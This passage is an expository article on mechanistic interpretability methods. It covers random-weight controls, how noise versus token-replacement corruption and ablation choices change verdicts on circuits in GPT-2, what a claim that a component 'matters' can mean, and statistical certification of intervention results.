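*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks, in which researchers repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights to see whether the analysis still produces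 an explanation. Researchers can also randomise a single block, or use a partly trained copy to test whether a result depends on later training.

This control would have immediately revealed the problem in the IOI experiment with shared names, because the random models scored 100%. When the names were new, the control distinguished the trained model from the random one.

A network can pass this control and still give misleading results, because a parasite feature may depend on directions that only training creates, such as one that changes a verb from singular to plural. A hypothesis that is almost certainly false, such as the one about gender and verbs, is a better control here. If the same kind of map fits this hypothesis as well as a more plausible one, a high score for the plausible one is weak evidence for it.

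### Limiting the map

Researchers could also prefer the simplest map that works. The IOI results give this some support, because simple maps succeeded only once training was well under way. But there is no agreed way to trade complexity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never resolved it. They lean towards linear maps because the scores of these maps followed the model's accuracy most closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, though, which suggests they had learned part of the task.

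We could also limit how much a map may stretch activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. If we imposed this limit on both an alignment map and its inverse, only rotations and reflections would remain. That would exclude the earlier map from gender to verbs, but not every parasite feature.

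Keeping edited activations close to natural ones, as the counterfactual latent loss does, makes dormant pathways less likely, but it does not rule out a lookup table. If a natural activation clearly produces the wanted answer, very similar activations will too, and the map can insert one of those.

All these limits narrow the set of explanations a researcher may propose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is the right remedy when the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations, but that causal methods more often face overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the network's behavior. A stricter map will not show which of these pathways the network relies on. Researchers need more targeted interventions for that, such as path patching.

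## How the choice of edit changes the verdict on a component

Researchers who use path patching and other targeted interventions still have to make choices, and reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. The same attention head can look helpful after one edit and harmful after another, and the same circuit can seem to explain nearly all of a behaviour or none of it.

### Corrupting a prompt with noise or with another name

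Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring components to their clean activations. One adds strong random noise to the input embeddings of the key tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

One test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. When noise had been used to corrupt the input, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that the early-middle MLP layers recall facts. When tokens had been replaced instead, the peak barely stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave a sharper result than noise.

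When noise corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name in the IOI task, one of the heads that detect the repetition seemed to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The head reads the noisy vectors almost directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

Noise also disrupted the name-copying heads, which on clean prompts give the correct name 58% of their attention on average. Token replacement kept this pattern and only swapped the two names' roles, while noise left the heads with 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, they recovered all of the lost logit difference after token replacement (104%) but only 49% after noise. The restored activations were clean in both cases, so the weaker result came from the state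 of the rest of the network. They therefore recommend token replacement where possible, though they call their evidence about noise tentative.

### Measuring the output

The choice of output measure can also hide a component. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the correct name's score. After token replacement, the correct name's average probability was only 0.03, so no edit could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower bound, revealed both heads.

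A head that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference between two names. This is convenient for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not for studying why it outputs a name at all.

### Testing a whole circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. They call this score faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes in method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies.

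The result also depended on whether averaging across prompts came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues then used a small transformer whose algorithm they knew because it was compiled rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection passes the characters' positions to an attention head. This connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the position information intact because every input has the same positions, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information. Three automatic methods for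 finding circuits recovered this network's circuit perfectly when researchers used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to judge the results. The methods' earlier apparent mistakes on this network arose only because researchers had used one kind to search and the other to judge.

### Later evidence

Some results are the same under every ablation tried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model went back to ordinary addition and scored 0% on the altered sums and 100% on the normal ones. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method tailored to each prompt gave the same result.

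Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that the replacement value made little difference when they ablated circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in five language models. The damage from zero ablation and the damage from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The method used to find the circuit mattered far more. Two methods for estimating component importance produced circuits for the same task that shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

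The best components to edit can also depend on the kind of edit. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) chose attention heads in several ways and then steered them to make a model answer in verse when the prompt asked for prose. The table gives success rates for Qwen-14B, averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads.

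| How they chose the heads | Adding a difference of averages | Overwriting with an average |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Zero ablation | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Probes | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| At random | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Zero ablation picked the best heads for one kind of steering and the worst for the other.

In response to such results, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend repeating the whole circuit search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes. Another safeguard is to compare a circuit with random circuits of equal size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 random circuits for each circuit it tests.

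### Five claims about a component

Part of the disagreement arises because "this component matters" can mean at least five things:

1. It can change the behaviour, because some edit to it changes the output.
2. The behaviour needs it and fails without it.
3. It suffices, so the behaviour survives or returns when only this component has the right information.
4. It normally carries the variable in question.
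5. It is the only place that does.

The first claim is the easiest to establish, but it is also the weakest because edits elsewhere in the network may work just as well, as Stoehr, Du and colleagues note in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024).

If one task needs a component, every other task may need it too. With one of the two circuit search methods in Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

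Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, separated the third claim from the fifth. They searched GPT-2 small for two circuits with as little overlap as possible, each able to do the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. One circuit had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. Both reached 100% accuracy, so neither is the only circuit sufficient for the task.

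Yet removing either circuit from the full network reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance. Removing the first circuit also removed the 96 connections it shares with the second, but left the second circuit's other 1,193 in place. Either the shared connections are crucial or connections outside the second circuit interfere with it. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. The experiment shows that several sets of connections can each do the task alone, but a set that works when all other connections are zero may not work the same way in the intact network.

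Results from single and joint edits can differ just as sharply. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gave language models extra training so they could do a task with fewer connections. On a task about documentation in Python code, removing the whole remaining circuit reduced median accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 97%. But in the largest circuit for this task, removing a single connection never lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points or more.

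The table sets each kind of result against the claims it supports.

| Result | Supports | Alternatives still open |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | This edit does not change this measure on these inputs | Another encoding, a second copy or a backup; an edit that is too weak; a measure that cannot register the effect |
| Partial effect | The component can change the behaviour | Other contributors; self-repair; an edit that captures only part of the variable or disturbs something else |
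| Full effect from ablating or corrupting | The behaviour needs something in this activation | A general signal, such as "output a name"; damage from an unnatural value |
| Full effect from restoring or patching | The activation suffices, given the rest of that run | Other components that also suffice; a dormant pathway |
| Full effect only from a joint edit | The set as a whole is needed or suffices | Copies or backups, if the edit corrupts; steps that depend on each other, if it restores; members that contribute nothing |

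No row establishes the fourth claim. To show that a component normally carries a variable, a researcher also needs evidence that the component's activation changes with the variable on ordinary inputs, and that later components read the variable from that activation. The fifth claim requires a search for alternatives, and if the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

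### When a null result is informative

A null result counts against a hypothesis if the experiment would have shown an effect had the hypothesis been true. Researchers can check this with a positive control, applying the same kind of edit where they already know it should work. If patching changes the answer at a known location but not at the proposed one, the null result is probably not due to a fault in the code or the output measure.

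The edit also has to be strong enough. It should change the component at least as much as ordinary inputs do, and it should cover all of the variable's dimensions.

Finally, the researcher has to say which alternative explanation a null result would support. If the alternative is that a second head also suffices, for example, the researcher has to ablate both heads together.

One of Li and Subramani's null results meets these conditions fairly well. Ablating the MLP neurons that their search selected for the IOI task left accuracy unchanged. The same kind of ablation seriously damaged performance on other tasks, so the method can produce an effect. Ablating the heads and MLP layers selected for IOI did reduce accuracy, so the behaviour can be disrupted. Attention heads are also an obvious alternative, since they make up the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and a search limited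 to MLP neurons could not select them.

MLP neurons may still contribute despite this result. The neurons selected for a task were those that ranked highly on at least half of its prompts, and across tasks they typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that ranked highly on any one prompt. The null result is therefore good evidence against a fixed set of important MLP neurons, but weak evidence against the possibility that the model uses different neurons for different sentences.

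In Senthil Kumar's IOI experiment, patching the proposed variable in the condensed circuit changed the answer as predicted in 93% of cases. The rate was 3% for a random set of connections and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis. These controls show that the test can fail when the hypothesis is wrong.

### Certified interventional fidelity

A null result also needs a limit on how large an undetected effect could be. If an edit changes the output on none of 200 randomly chosen prompts, the true share of prompts affected could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

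Asiaee proposes a general way to attach such limits, called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs $D$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The claim is then about one number, the average score over both distributions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ i\sim \Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big].$$

If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the measured average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

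$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 tests.

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes this margin too optimistic. Asiaee's method instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at every sample size at once, so researchers can stop at any time.

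With this method, a researcher can also test likely failures more often without biasing the score. Suppose difficult interventions make up 10% of the declared distribution, but the researcher draws them 37% of the time. Each difficult result then gets a weight of 0.10/0.37 ≈ 0.27, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.90/0.63 ≈ 1.43, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity.

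Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the interventions swapped each retained neuron's value with probability 0.1, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The more efficient version of the method needed only 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a swap probability of 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%, so an agreement score here is almost meaningless unless it is reported with its intervention distribution.

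On the IOI task, restoring three name-copying heads recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and restoring a circuit of thirteen heads recovered 97.2%. Both passed the 90% threshold after about 100 tests. These certificates show that each set is nearly sufficient under the declared conditions, but not whether the other ten heads belong to the mechanism. Asiaee accepts that the method estimates a chosen quantity without showing that it is the right one. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so recoveries of 60% and 140% average to 80%. This would hide some of the overshooting that Miller and colleagues observed.

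### Are causal roles relative to the edit?

A component may have a causal role only relative to a class of inputs and interventions. Méloux and colleagues describe a component's importance as "not a fixed property" because it depends on the prompts and how the researcher corrupts them. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In their compiled network, the connection is necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation.

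Once a researcher has specified the inputs, the interventions and the measure, the result is a fact about the network, so the answers are not arbitrary. The claim being tested also often determines some of these choices. For example, Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections.

Some interventions also keep a network closer to its normal operation than others. The repetition-detecting head that looked harmful under noise may have been harmful in that run, but its attention pattern had broken down. Token replacement preserves the usual attention patterns, so it gives better evidence of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

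However, edits that stay close to normal operation are not always the best choice. The compiled network uses the characters' positions on every input, but patching between two ordinary inputs cannot reveal this because the positions never vary. Zero ablation reveals it by creating a state that never occurs naturally. Reporting both results shows that the network needs the positions, but that they do not explain why its answers differ between inputs.
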